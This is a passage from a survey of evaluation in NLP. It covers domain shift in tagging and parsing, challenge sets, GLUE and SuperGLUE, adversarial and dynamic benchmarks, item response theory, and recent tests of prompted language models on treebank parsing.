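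The two tests of the Berkeley parser give a rough estimate of how much mismatched tree conventions matter. The 2012 competition trained and tested it on trees with matching conventions, and its F1 fell by 11.1 points from the *Journal* to the web. Fried and colleagues trained it on the original *Journal* trees, and its F1 fell by 12.7 points. The comparison is loose because the tests used different parts of the web treebank and training sets of different sizes, but it suggests that most of the drop does not come from mismatched conventions. Researchers can avoid much of the mismatch by training on the revised *Journal* trees of Bies and colleagues, which follow the same conventions as the web treebank.

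Converting phrase trees to dependency links adds errors on new text. The converter in the 2012 competition needed a conjunction to recognise a list. Web writers often leave it out, so the converter labelled many lists as appositions, as if each item were another name for the previous one. The output of phrase-tree parsers went through the same converter, so the same mistakes in their output counted as correct. Parsers that predicted links directly could not have learned these mistakes from newspaper text. Petrov and McDonald call this a "spurious domain shift". It may be one reason why the best converted phrase parser had a higher labelled attachment score (83.79) than the winner of the dependency track (83.46).

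In 2019 Guillaume Wisniewski and François Yvon compared training and test corpora by adapting Dickinson and Meurers's method of searching for identical text with different labels. They applied it to Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks in many languages, and argued that differences in annotation may explain some of the variation in tagging accuracy between corpora.

### Long-distance links

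An out-of-domain test still averages over every word, so a rare construction hardly affects the score. Challenge sets avoid this by testing only such constructions. *Unbounded Dependency Recovery for Parser Evaluation* (Rimell, Clark and Steedman, 2009) tests constructions in which a word belongs with a verb or preposition that may be many words away. In *the paper which I wrote*, *paper* is the object of *wrote*. Any number of clauses can come between them, as in *the paper which she said you thought I wrote*. The treebank marks such links with empty elements, which EVALB discards, so a parser can miss all of them without losing any F1.

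Rimell and colleagues collected about 100 sentences for each of seven constructions and used 80 of each as the test set. For six constructions, they searched the *Journal* and Brown trees for the relevant markers, left out the *Journal* sections that parsers train on, and checked each candidate by hand. The questions came from a question-answering competition. They annotated only the long-distance links, and scored each parser on the percentage of these that it found:

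| Construction | Example | Share of treebank sentences (%) | C&C | Enju | Stanford | BLLIP with added links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object relative | *the paper which I wrote* | 1.4 | 59.3 | 47.3 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| Reduced object relative | *the paper I wrote* | 2.8 | 62.6 | 65.9 | 1.1 | 41.8 |
| Subject relative | *the instrument that measures depth* | 7.4 | 80.0 | 82.1 | 74.7 | 56.8 |
| Free relative | *I heard what she said* | 1.3 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
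| Object question | *What did you eat?* | not counted | 27.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 27.5 |
| Shared final element | *Mary saw and Susan bought the book* | 1.2 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 45.4 | 40.8 |
| Subject of an embedded clause | *the plan that she considered foolish* | 0.4 | 22.4 | 32.9 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| All | | | 53.6 | 54.4 | 38.1 | 35.7 |

A fifth parser, RASP, found 25.3 per cent. C&C and Enju did best because they use grammars that represent these links directly. The last column gives results for a program that adds such links to the BLLIP parser's trees. BLLIP was among the best parsers on the *Journal* at the time, yet with this program it found fewer links than the Stanford parser, which had a lower F1. Rimell and colleagues could not explain why the program did so badly, so the program may be at fault rather than BLLIP's trees.

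Most of the difficulty seems to come from a lack of training examples. Newspapers contain few questions, and when Rimell and colleagues switched C&C to a model trained on questions, its score on them rose from 27.5 to 81.2 per cent. C&C could not correctly analyse *shadows that they imagined were Apaches* because its training data contained no examples of *imagined* used in this way. Other errors were ordinary wrong attachments. In *a series of pipes and a pressure-measuring chamber which record* the water level, C&C linked *record* to the chamber but not to the series of pipes.

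Differences in conventions were a problem for this test too. In *Honolulu, which is the center of the warning system*, some parsers treat *is* as the head of the clause and others treat *center* as the head. Rimell and colleagues accepted both analyses, so they had to score much of the output by hand.

These constructions make up a fraction of a per cent of all links, so parsing every one correctly would barely change an attachment score. But by the counts in the table, about one treebank sentence in seven contains at least one. Rimell and colleagues also point out that some errors matter more than others. If someone asks *What do frogs eat?* and a program treats the question as asking what eats frogs, it answers "Herons", and the rarity of such questions doesn't help the user. Their results are for parsers from 2009 and don't show how parsers with BERT would do.

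### Nouns and verbs

*A Challenge Set and Methods for Noun-Verb Ambiguity* (2018), by Ali Elkahky, Kellie Webster and two colleagues, gave taggers a similar test. They collected more than 30,000 real sentences, each with a word that could be a noun or a verb and a context that made the choice non-trivial. They wanted to count a well-known kind of tagging error that doesn't show up in *Journal* scores.

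Taggers whose *Journal* scores were within one point of each other got between 57 and 75 per cent on this set, where random guessing would get about half the answers right. When Elkahky and colleagues gave the strongest tagger contextual word embeddings and extra training examples of the same ambiguity, it reached 89 per cent.

They also showed that the distinction matters in practice, which is rarely done for challenge sets. A program that reads text aloud has to identify *record* as a noun or a verb to pronounce it correctly. Using the improved tagger cut errors in choosing between such pronunciations by 28 per cent compared with the best earlier trained system.

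### Sentences chosen because taggers fail

The noun-verb set and the long-distance set each target a construction. *A Challenging Data Set for Evaluating Part-of-Speech Taggers* (Wahde, Suvanto and Della Vedova, 2024) instead selects sentences that taggers get wrong. The sentences come from Wiktionary, an online dictionary that groups its example sentences by part of speech, so the class of one word in each sentence is known. Wahde and colleagues extracted about 67,000 sentences and removed ambiguous and mislabelled ones by hand. They then ran four taggers and kept the 2,227 sentences in which at least one tagger got that word wrong.

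| Tagger | Accuracy on treebank samples (%) | Accuracy on the new set (%) | Errors on the new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brill | 90.3 | 47.3 | 1,174 |
| Hunpos | 98.7 | 48.2 | 1,154 |
| Perceptron | 97.4 | 56.1 | 978 |
| Stanford | 96.7 | 67.3 | 728 |
| Flair (not used in the selection) | 97.2 | 86.8 | 294 |

All the scores use a few broad word classes instead of the Penn tags. Hunpos is a new version of TnT, and its score of 98.7 is probably too high because the samples came from the whole treebank, including the text Hunpos was trained on.

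Wahde and colleagues concede that their selection lowers the first four scores artificially. Each sentence was included because at least one of the four taggers got it wrong, so their average accuracy could not have exceeded 75 per cent. The four can still be compared with each other, because the set keeps every sentence that any of them got wrong and so contains all the errors they made on the full collection. The Stanford tagger made the fewest of these errors.

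Flair's accuracy of 86.8 per cent is probably well below what it would get on the full collection, because the selection removed most of the sentences that were easy for the other taggers. The selection also removed any sentence that Flair alone got wrong, which exaggerates its lead over the other four.

Some of the errors may again be differences in convention. No tagger got any of the 16 conjunctions right. Wahde and colleagues suggest that the training data lacked such uses, but the conversion to broad classes is a more likely cause. The usual conversion turns every IN tag into a preposition, even on a conjunction such as *because*. Flair also mislabeled *used* in *He bought a used car*, where the expected answer is adjective. A tagger that follows Penn conventions may well call it a participle, which converts to verb, and Manning had counted the similar *discontinued operations* as unclear.

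Other errors cannot be explained this way. Flair labelled *lit* as a noun in *He walked down the lit corridor*, but tagged the sentence correctly when Wahde and colleagues replaced *lit* with *dark*. In about a third of the sentences where a tagger took a verb for a noun, it tagged no word as a verb, as with *The glue sets in five minutes*. Many of the missed words, such as *text* used as a verb, have become common only since 1989. A challenge set like this is therefore better for studying how taggers fail than for measuring how often they fail.

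### What the *Journal* ranking still predicts

The 2012 competition gives the clearest evidence, because many systems were scored on the same two tests. In the dependency track, the seven entries with the highest labelled attachment scores on the *Journal* were also the top seven on the web, so a poor *Journal* score reliably predicted a poor web score. Within the top seven, however, the *Journal* order did not predict the web order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.04. The winner on the web came seventh on the *Journal*, 2.2 points behind the leader there. The two orders agreed better in the smaller constituency track, where the same parser won both tests.

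The tagging scores show the same weakness. The dependency track winner's tagger scored 97.29 per cent on the *Journal*, almost half a point below the best. On the web, it scored 92.90 per cent, 1.6 points above the tagger that had led on the *Journal*.

Parsers that nearly tie on the *Journal* can differ more on other text. The two parsers with BERT were 0.07 apart in F1 on the *Journal*, but the in-order parser led by 0.21 on Genia, 0.43 on Brown and 0.55 on the web. Fried and colleagues found that its advantage was largest on phrases of more than 30 or 40 words, which are too rare in section 23 to affect the score. Conversely, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found that a barely significant lead on the *Journal* often disappeared on Brown.

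A gap of several points on the *Journal* still predicts which of two systems will do better on other prose, and this held for the neural parsers on all three corpora. Today's best systems differ by only a few tenths, which is too little to predict this. Someone choosing between them for emails or medical abstracts would learn more from testing them on a few hundred labelled sentences of that text than from their scores on section 23.

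## 2018 to 2025: replacing worn-out tests with harder or renewed ones

Parsing researchers have used section 23 for about thirty years, and scores on it are still rising slowly. Researchers who test general language understanding have worn out their benchmarks in a year or two, so they have had more reason to look for replacements. They have tried harder tests, tests that people extend whenever systems improve, and new ways of scoring existing items.

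### GLUE and SuperGLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing tests of English into one suite. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, and whether two questions mean the same thing. A system's GLUE score is its average over the nine tests.

The best score on GLUE was 70.0 at its launch in April 2018 and 83.9 by 24 May 2019. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured how well people did, to see how much room models had left to improve. The researchers gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then had five of them label each of up to 500 test items. The majority answers scored 87.1. XLNet passed that in early July with 88.4, within fifteen months of the launch, though it beat people on only four of the nine tasks.

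That human score was a low standard. On the question pairs, the crowdworkers got 80.4 per cent right and BERT got 89.3. But BERT had learned from 364,000 labelled pairs, and Nangia and Bowman could not find simple instructions that matched the labels. On items where all five crowdworkers agreed, people's lead over BERT across the whole suite grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Some of the models' success therefore came from learning the annotators' habits, as it does in tagging.

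Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built *SuperGLUE*, a harder successor to GLUE. They asked other researchers for tasks, received about 30 proposals, and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. The remaining eight included reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to. People scored 89.8 and the best system based on BERT scored 71.5. To limit overfitting, the organisers kept the test labels private and allowed each user six submissions a month, whereas anyone with a copy of the treebank can run a parser on section 23 as often as they like.

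By April 2021, about two years after SuperGLUE's release, models ranked above people on its leaderboard. The human score was again uncertain. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), some of the task scores behind it came from only 100 test items. If people get 90 of 100 items right, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about six points either way.

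### Tests that change in rounds

Choosing harder tasks had bought only two years. A dynamic benchmark is an attempt to avoid this by adding new items whenever models improve. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built one for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Each round has four steps:

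1. A crowdworker gets a passage and one of the three labels, and writes a statement that deserves this label but that the current model will get wrong. The worker sees the model's answer at once and can try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
2. Other people check each statement that fooled the model, without relying on the writer's word. Two normally suffice, and a third breaks a tie.
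3. The researchers build the test set only from errors that the checkers have confirmed. The training set also gets the statements that the model handled correctly.
4. The researchers train a new model on the old and new training data, and the next round starts against that model.

One passage, for example, contrasted melee weapons, used in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. A worker wrote *Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat*. The sentence contradicts the passage, but the model labeled it as following from the passage.

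Nie and colleagues ran three rounds. The models to fool were BERT in the first and groups of models based on RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pre-trained version of BERT, in the other two:

| Round | Model to fool | Confirmed errors (% of statements) | Average tries | Average seconds per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.33 | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.07 | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with more training data | 8.60 | 6.4 | 284 |

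The error rate rose slightly in the third round because Nie and colleagues added news, fiction and transcripts to the Wikipedia passages used in the first two rounds. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.92 per cent.

The tests became harder. A RoBERTa model trained on all the data, including the new rounds, scored 92.6 per cent on an older NLI test, but 73.8, 48.9 and 44.4 per cent on the test sets of the three rounds. Guessing would score about 33 per cent.

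*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public website with four tasks. By then, people had fooled the models on 33.2 per cent of items in NLI, 33.7 in question answering, 35.0 in sentiment analysis and 43.9 in hate speech detection. These rates are hard to interpret because all but about 1,000 of the 170,294 NLI items seem to come from the three earlier rounds, where the overall rate of confirmed errors was 9.5 per cent, so the website must have counted errors differently. *Dynatask* (2022) added software for setting up new tasks on the site.

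### The dispute over adversarial tests

Kiela and colleagues argued that a static test soon stops measuring progress. Models reach the human score while still failing on simple sentences outside the test, partly because they learn quirks of the test data. Items that fool the best current model always leave room for a better model to improve on its score. They also argued that a system's worst-case performance matters more than its average when people rely on it for something critical.

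They argued that researchers already work with scores that can't be compared over time. The yearly machine translation competitions use new test sets, and nobody expects a score from 2014 to be comparable with one from 2016. They recommended testing each model on every past round and on good static tests, with more weight on recent rounds. They conceded that the method is expensive, at about $1.00 per checked item compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two earlier NLI collections, but thought the items might stay useful for longer.

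Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that the standard benchmarks were broken but rejected tests built from a model's errors as the remedy. They mainly objected that such a test rewards a new model for being different from the old one as well as for being better. Suppose a new tagger makes the same number of mistakes as the old one, but on different words. On a test made only of the old tagger's mistakes, the old one scores zero and the new one scores 100 per cent. Collecting errors also removes the kinds of sentence the old model handles well, so a new model can get worse at them without losing points.

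They proposed four requirements for a benchmark instead:

- **Validity:** a system that scores clearly higher should really be better at the task, on any reasonable test of it.
- **Reliable annotation:** the labels should be correct, and the scoring should allow for items on which people legitimately disagree.
- **Statistical power:** the test should be large or hard enough to detect any difference that matters.
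- **No reward for bias:** a system should not gain points by reproducing harmful social stereotypes.

The third requirement becomes expensive near the ceiling. Going from 98 to 98.1 per cent removes the same share of errors as going from 80 to 81, but Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items. This follows from McNemar's test if the two systems disagree on the same share of items, q, at both levels. The number of items needed for a given z is

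n = z²q/d²,

where d is the gap in accuracy, so a gap ten times smaller needs a hundred times more items. But two systems at 98 per cent have fewer errors to disagree about. If q shrinks in proportion to the error rate, ten times as many items are enough. The tagging test set is already large enough to detect a gain of about 0.1 of a point, so its main weaknesses are in validity and annotation.

### Do adversarial tests rank models fairly?

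The results of Nie and colleagues already contain some evidence for Bowman and Dahl's objection. RoBERTa beat XLNet by about a point on ordinary NLI tests and by 6.2 points on the first round, where workers had tried to fool BERT. XLNet led by 1.8 points on the second round and 3.9 on the third, where workers had tried to fool RoBERTa. Both models were trained on the same data. The 1.8-point gap could be chance, since that test had only 1,000 items, but the change between the first and third rounds is too large to be chance.

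In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues tested the objection by using a program instead of people to find the hard items. The program trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of random subsets of the items. It throws out the items that most of these classifiers get right, then repeats this on what is left. They did this with 18 models on four data sets and scored all 18 models on each filtered test.

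Filtering with a stronger model made the test harder for nearly every model. On one NLI set, most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent before filtering, and none scored above 45 per cent after filtering with the strongest model. But the models' ranking depended on which model did the filtering. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, a model usually dropped several places on the test made with its own pre-trained network, and none rose. Part of this instability arose because filtering squeezed the scores into a range of about ten points, where a few items can change a model's rank.

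The filter also kept items on which the original annotators had disagreed, and it kept more of them when the model was stronger. A filter applied to the *Journal* tags would probably do the same, throwing out the easy words and keeping cases such as *worth* and *the '30s*, for which there may be no right answer.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of training on adversarial data in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either with a model to fool or without one. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a varied set of tests from other domains.

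Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few, so they ran 20. They collected three sets of 11,000 statements about the same ten passages. One set was written without a model, one against a fixed model, and one against a model retrained after every round. They tested the results on about 1,000 statements that NLI researchers had written without a model. For the first four rounds, the data written without a model worked best. After 20, the model trained on data from the retrained-model method made 26 per cent fewer errors than the one trained on data written without a model. This supports the method as a source of training data, at least for a few passages that workers cover thoroughly. It doesn't answer the complaint about fairness, since the final test was not adversarial.

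The theoretical results are also mixed. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) models the rounds mathematically and proves that they can help, but finds the benefit more subtle than hoped and the added complexity considerable.

### Item response theory

Another approach keeps the old items and changes how much each one counts. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who may have answered different questions. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's characteristics together, from a table of who answered which items correctly. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) brought it into NLP, on the grounds that an item every system gets right, or every system gets wrong, does not help distinguish between them.

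Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, use a version with three characteristics per item. The chance that a system with ability θ gets the item right is

p = γ + (1 − γ)/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β))).

Here β is the item's difficulty, α is its discrimination (how sharply the chance of success rises with ability) and γ is the chance that a very weak system guesses correctly. Suppose two good systems have abilities of 1.0 and 1.5, and guessing never helps:

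| Item | Discrimination α | Difficulty β | Weaker system right (%) | Stronger system right (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 2 | −3 | 99.97 | 99.99 | 0.02 |
| Well matched | 2 | 1.25 | 37.8 | 62.2 | 24.5 |
| Too hard | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Right difficulty, poor discrimination | 0.2 | 1.25 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 2.5 |

A saturated test consists mostly of items like the first one. Plain accuracy counts all items equally, so the few like the second have little effect on the score.

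Vania and colleagues fitted this model to the answers of 18 pre-trained models, each at five stages of training, on 29 test sets. For each item they calculated how steeply the curve rises at the best model's ability, which indicates how well the item could separate that model from a slightly better one. By this measure, two large NLI sets were of little further use for separating top models, while HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short description, was still useful. The measure was stable when they left out the four strongest models and repeated the fit on the rest, with a correlation of 0.955 between the new and old values.

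In 2021, *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, by Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, proposed basing leaderboards on item response theory. Such leaderboards can also help researchers find items with suspicious labels and decide what to annotate next.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, gave different models different questions, as some computerised school exams do with students. They used the answers of 102 language models to estimate each question's difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The program then picks, one at a time, the question that gives the most information about the model being tested. Without guessing, this information is α²p(1 − p), where α is the question's discrimination and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. For a given α, it is largest when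 p is one half, so a correct answer leads to a harder question and a wrong one to an easier question.

They tested this on partly trained language models by checking how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark for the same skill. With ten questions, the adaptive method's predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for ordinary accuracy on ten random questions. With 500 questions the errors were 8.3 and 9.1, so the advantage is mostly in needing fewer questions. The method also helped with saturation. In the last 30 per cent of one model's training, its accuracy on HellaSwag stopped rising while its estimated ability kept improving. Among 100 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average and the adaptive method 0.01.

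The method can detect only those differences between models that show up in their answers to the available questions. Every question that all 102 models had missed received the same maximum difficulty estimate, so a much stronger model would soon run out of questions that could measure it. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly.

### New questions on a schedule

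Some benchmarks for language models replace their questions at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has found a weakness. LiveBench, which appeared in 2024, takes questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems and records their dates, so users can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. The main purpose is to stop models from scoring well because they have seen the answers, but renewal also lets the organisers raise the difficulty.

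New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a rise from 60 to 65 between two editions may not show that models improved. The most reliable remedy is to run the old models on the new questions. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) built *Dynaboard*, a service connected to Dynabench, for this purpose. Developers submit the model itself, so the service can run it on each later test. This would have helped Gorman and Bedrick, because some of the taggers they studied no longer ran.

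Item response theory can link two editions of a test with less work if they share some questions. Researchers use the known difficulty of the shared questions to estimate the ability of new models, then use those estimates to place the new questions on the old difficulty scale. The shared questions have to stay secret, because if new models have been trained on them, the models will appear more able, and the new questions harder, than they are.

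### What tagging and parsing could borrow

Web treebanks and challenge sets already provide harder tests of tagging and parsing. The Wiktionary set of Wahde and colleagues resembles a single round of adversarial data collection that uses existing sentences, and it has the bias that Bowman and Dahl describe.

A full version of the method with human writers is harder to set up. Dynabench was limited to tasks in which it is easy to tell whether a model is wrong, and checking a whole tree takes an expert. But a tagging round could test just one word in each sentence. Someone with no training in grammar can write *The glue sets in five minutes* and see that a tagger has labeled *sets* a noun, and another person can confirm the error. Bowman and Dahl also mention ZombiLingo, a game in which players annotate dependency links, but warn that experts need a lot of time to make such a task into an enjoyable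 game.

Researchers can also find hard sentences in ordinary newspaper text, without having people write them. Flair's tags differ from the gold standard at least once in 39 per cent of the sentences in the standard test. Item response theory could help choose among these sentences. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) uses difficulty and discrimination to decide which items are worth the cost of human judgement. Its formula also includes a maximum chance of success for each item, which would suit words that the annotators tagged inconsistently, such as *worth*.

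Reweighting the existing *Journal* test would be riskier. Vania and colleagues left out tagging and parsing because they needed items that a system gets simply right or wrong. Single tags meet this condition, but the method also assumes that items are independent, and tags in the same sentence are not. Wrong labels are a larger problem. In most tests, strong systems miss a mislabelled item about as often as weak ones, so the item gets little weight. But if better taggers reproduce the annotators' consistent mistakes more often, the mislabelled items will seem to separate strong systems from weak ones very well and will gain weight.

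Tagging and parsing tests are affordable to renew regularly. Marcus and colleagues found that tagging by hand took 44 minutes per 1,000 words. At that speed, one annotator could label a new test set as large as sections 22 to 24 in about 95 hours. The students who built the Multi-domain Constituency Treebank produced about 25 trees an hour, so a new section 23 would take one person about 96 hours. By contrast, Bowman and Dahl estimated that an NLI test of 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars.

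Consistency would be harder to achieve, because the students in the *Journal* experiment by Berzak and colleagues disagreed on more tags than the best taggers get wrong. New annotators would therefore shift every tagger's score by more than the gaps between the taggers. The annotators could measure this shift by relabelling a few hundred sentences from the old test sections in the same way and scoring the same taggers against both sets of labels.

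## 2023 to 2026: language models asked to tag and parse

Since 2023, researchers have tested how well general language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini can parse, although these models were trained to continue ordinary text and were not built to produce Penn Treebank trees. Researchers give the model a sentence with instructions, usually add a few other sentences with their gold trees, and score the tree it returns. Much like a new annotator on a treebank project, the model knows English but has to learn the project's conventions. Its weights don't change, so it can use only the prompt and what it absorbed from its original training text.

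Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers*, used a short prompt with five random trees from the training sections. One of the sentences in it is *Albany escaped embarrassingly unscathed*, which has this tree in the treebank (without the word tags):

```
(S (NP Albany)
   (VP escaped
       (S (ADJP embarrassingly unscathed)))
   .)
```

The adjective phrase (ADJP) has a second S above it because the annotators treated *embarrassingly unscathed* as a small clause with an unstated subject. Someone who understands the sentence has no reason to add that S. A parser that leaves it out gets all four of its phrases right but misses one of the five gold phrases, so its F1 is 88.9.

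### GPT-4 on the *Journal*

Zhang and colleagues compared four prompted models with the neural chart parser of Kitaev and Klein, trained on the *Journal* trees. They used section 23 and 1,000 sentences from the Multi-domain Constituency Treebank:

| Parser | F1 on the *Journal* | F1 on five other kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained chart parser | 95.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4 | 73.4 | 65.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.6 | 56.7 |
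| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 47.9 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 11.6 | 9.6 |

GPT-4's trees were too flat because it often left out intermediate phrases. It drew 14 per cent fewer phrases than the trained parser, and its recall (70.0) was lower than its precision (77.1). Zhang and colleagues also counted grammar rules such as NP → DT NN NN. GPT-4 used rules from the training sections 20,291 times and was right 81 per cent of the time. The trained parser used them 26,745 times and was right 96 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models do badly because they have never systematically learned the treebank's rules.

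GPT-4 made 3,791 flatness errors, against 2,736 for the trained parser, but it misplaced phrase boundaries more often, 4,944 times against the parser's 1,386. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a boundary error with a phrase drawn around *a young man* in *a young man's sport*. The treebank normally puts the possessive *'s* in the same phrase as the owner, so a phrase that stops at *man* gets no credit. Some boundary errors are therefore as much a matter of convention as the missing S.

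Zhang and colleagues then gave the models access to the treebank's rules in two steps. A program first checked that the tree contained exactly the words of the sentence, because models sometimes add, drop or change words, and reported any mismatch to the model. It then worked down the tree and looked up each rule in the training sections. If a rule never occurred there, the program found the five most similar rules that did, showed the model a treebank example of each, and prompted it for a new answer.

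This raised GPT-4 from 73.4 to 83.5 on the *Journal* and from 65.0 to 74.3 on the other text. When Zhang and colleagues used random examples instead, GPT-4 scored 75.2 on the *Journal*, so most of the gain came from showing it the relevant part of the treebank. The corrections introduced errors into about 4 per cent of the rules GPT-4 had got right at first. The improved *Journal* score is still below the 88.3 of the 2015 parser that first wrote out trees as strings of brackets, but that parser had trained on about 40,000 trees.

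### Newer models on other treebanks

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's models are far more capable. There appear to be no published *Journal* scores for prompted models from 2026, and the newer results come from other treebanks.

Two of these studies are on Arabic. Adel, Alhafni and Habash (2026), in *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models*, asked the models for 14 features of each word, including its part of speech, gender, number and case, and counted a word as correct only if all 14 were right. They also tested dependency parsing. For each test sentence, the prompt included the ten training sentences that shared the most character sequences with it, along with their gold labels. Abo Mokh, Adel and colleagues (2026), in *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank*, used the same method on 1,000 travel sentences in Standard Arabic and their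 translations into the dialects of Beirut, Cairo, Doha, Rabat and Tunis.

*AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026) built treebanks for nine African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, and gave the models five random examples. *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (Afridi, Ali and Passarotti, 2026) tested two open models on the English Web Treebank, using three examples with a similar mix and order of parts of speech to the test sentence.

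The table gives results, in per cent, for the best prompted model in each study. The last column shows how much of the gap between the model and the trained tool closed when the prompt included examples.

| Test | Model | No examples | With examples | Trained tool | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic news, all 14 features right | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.8 | 86.6 | 96.3 | 80 |
| Arabic in 13 genres, LAS | Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3 | 88.2 | 89.3 | 90 |
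| Arabic dialects and Standard Arabic, LAS (development text) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.0 | 87.3 | 88.9 | 91 |
| Nine African languages, LAS | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.4 | 59.2 | 77.5 | 48 |
| English web text, LAS | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.9 | 73.2 | 88.0 | 41 |

Gemini, given ten examples, scored 85.7 on the dialect treebank's test text, compared with 87.5 for the trained parser. Gemini led on only one of the six varieties, Tunis, by 0.2 points.

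The first row understates what Gemini can do, much as sentence accuracy makes a tagger look worse than token accuracy does. Averaged over single features, Gemini's F1 was 98.5 and the trained tool's was 99.6. An error in any of 14 features makes the whole word wrong, so small differences in each feature add up to a gap of almost ten points in the first row.

The English test closest to Penn tagging uses much older text. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) had models tag 5,681 tokens from 15 letters written between 1690 and 1784. The sample contains 139 different tags. The best accuracy was about 97 per cent, compared with 94.3 on the same letters for CLAWS, a conventional tagger that uses the same tagset. Macro F1, which weights rare and common tags equally, was only about 87. Tichý and colleagues left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's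 largest models because of their price, so current models may be able to exceed 97 per cent.

### Grammar or conventions?

One explanation for the gaps is that the language models have an incomplete grasp of grammar. Another is that the score measures how closely a system follows one annotation manual, which the trained tools, unlike the language models, have learned from thousands of sentences.

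The effect of examples mostly supports the second explanation. Ten Arabic trees can hardly teach a model Arabic, but they can show it which of several reasonable analyses the annotators chose. Adel and colleagues tested the effect of choosing different examples on Qwen3, an open model. Without examples, Qwen3 got all 14 features right on 14.1 per cent of words. With the ten most similar sentences as examples, it reached 78.0 per cent. With the ten least similar, it reached only 23.9 per cent, although they showed the output format just as well. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing how the annotators had labelled the same or similar words.

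In the dialect study, a parser trained only on the new treebank's 4,200 training sentences scored 86.3 on the development text. Gemini, given ten examples from the same 4,200 for each sentence it parsed, scored 87.3. The trained parser scored higher than Gemini only after Abo Mokh and colleagues added four other Arabic treebanks to its training data.

Tichý and colleagues found that examples can also be more useful than the manual. Putting the whole CLAWS tagging guide into the prompt gave about the same accuracy as putting in the tagged training letters, but macro F1 was about ten points lower with the guide. Many conventions for rare tags are evidently easier to copy from labelled text than to apply from a description.

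Some of the errors are also differences of convention. The Arabic word for *students* is feminine singular in form but masculine plural in meaning. Gemini often gave the gender and number that match the meaning, while the gold standard uses the form. On grammatical case, most of the gap came from words the annotators had marked as having undefined case. Gemini got 72.6 per cent of these right and the trained tool 94.4 per cent. On all other words, both were right about 98.5 per cent of the time.

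Annotation conventions can also lower a trained parser's score. Gemini initially beat the existing Arabic parser, 88.2 to 87.5, because the treebank allows a sentence to have several roots and the parser could produce only one. When Adel and colleagues removed that restriction, without retraining the parser, its score rose to 89.3.

Coppola (2026), in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, reports that many of the tags counted as errors for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, were arguably correct. The sample was only 25 sentences, and Coppola doesn't say how many of the errors were arguable. Tichý and colleagues give counts for another task, sorting 318 clauses with an *-ing* verb into three types. The best run disagreed with the gold standard on six clauses, while the researchers found two wrong labels and 15 doubtful ones in the gold standard itself. Like Manning, these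 researchers mostly looked at cases where the system and the gold standard differed, so they would have missed errors that the two shared.

But conventions cannot explain everything. Adel and colleagues gave every model the same ten examples, and the Arabic parsing scores still ranged from 67.4 for Llama 4 to 88.2 for Gemini. If the models lacked only knowledge of the conventions, the same examples should have brought their scores closer together. Some of the difference may come from how well each model learns from examples, but that doesn't explain why Llama 4 and Gemini were already 50 points apart without any.

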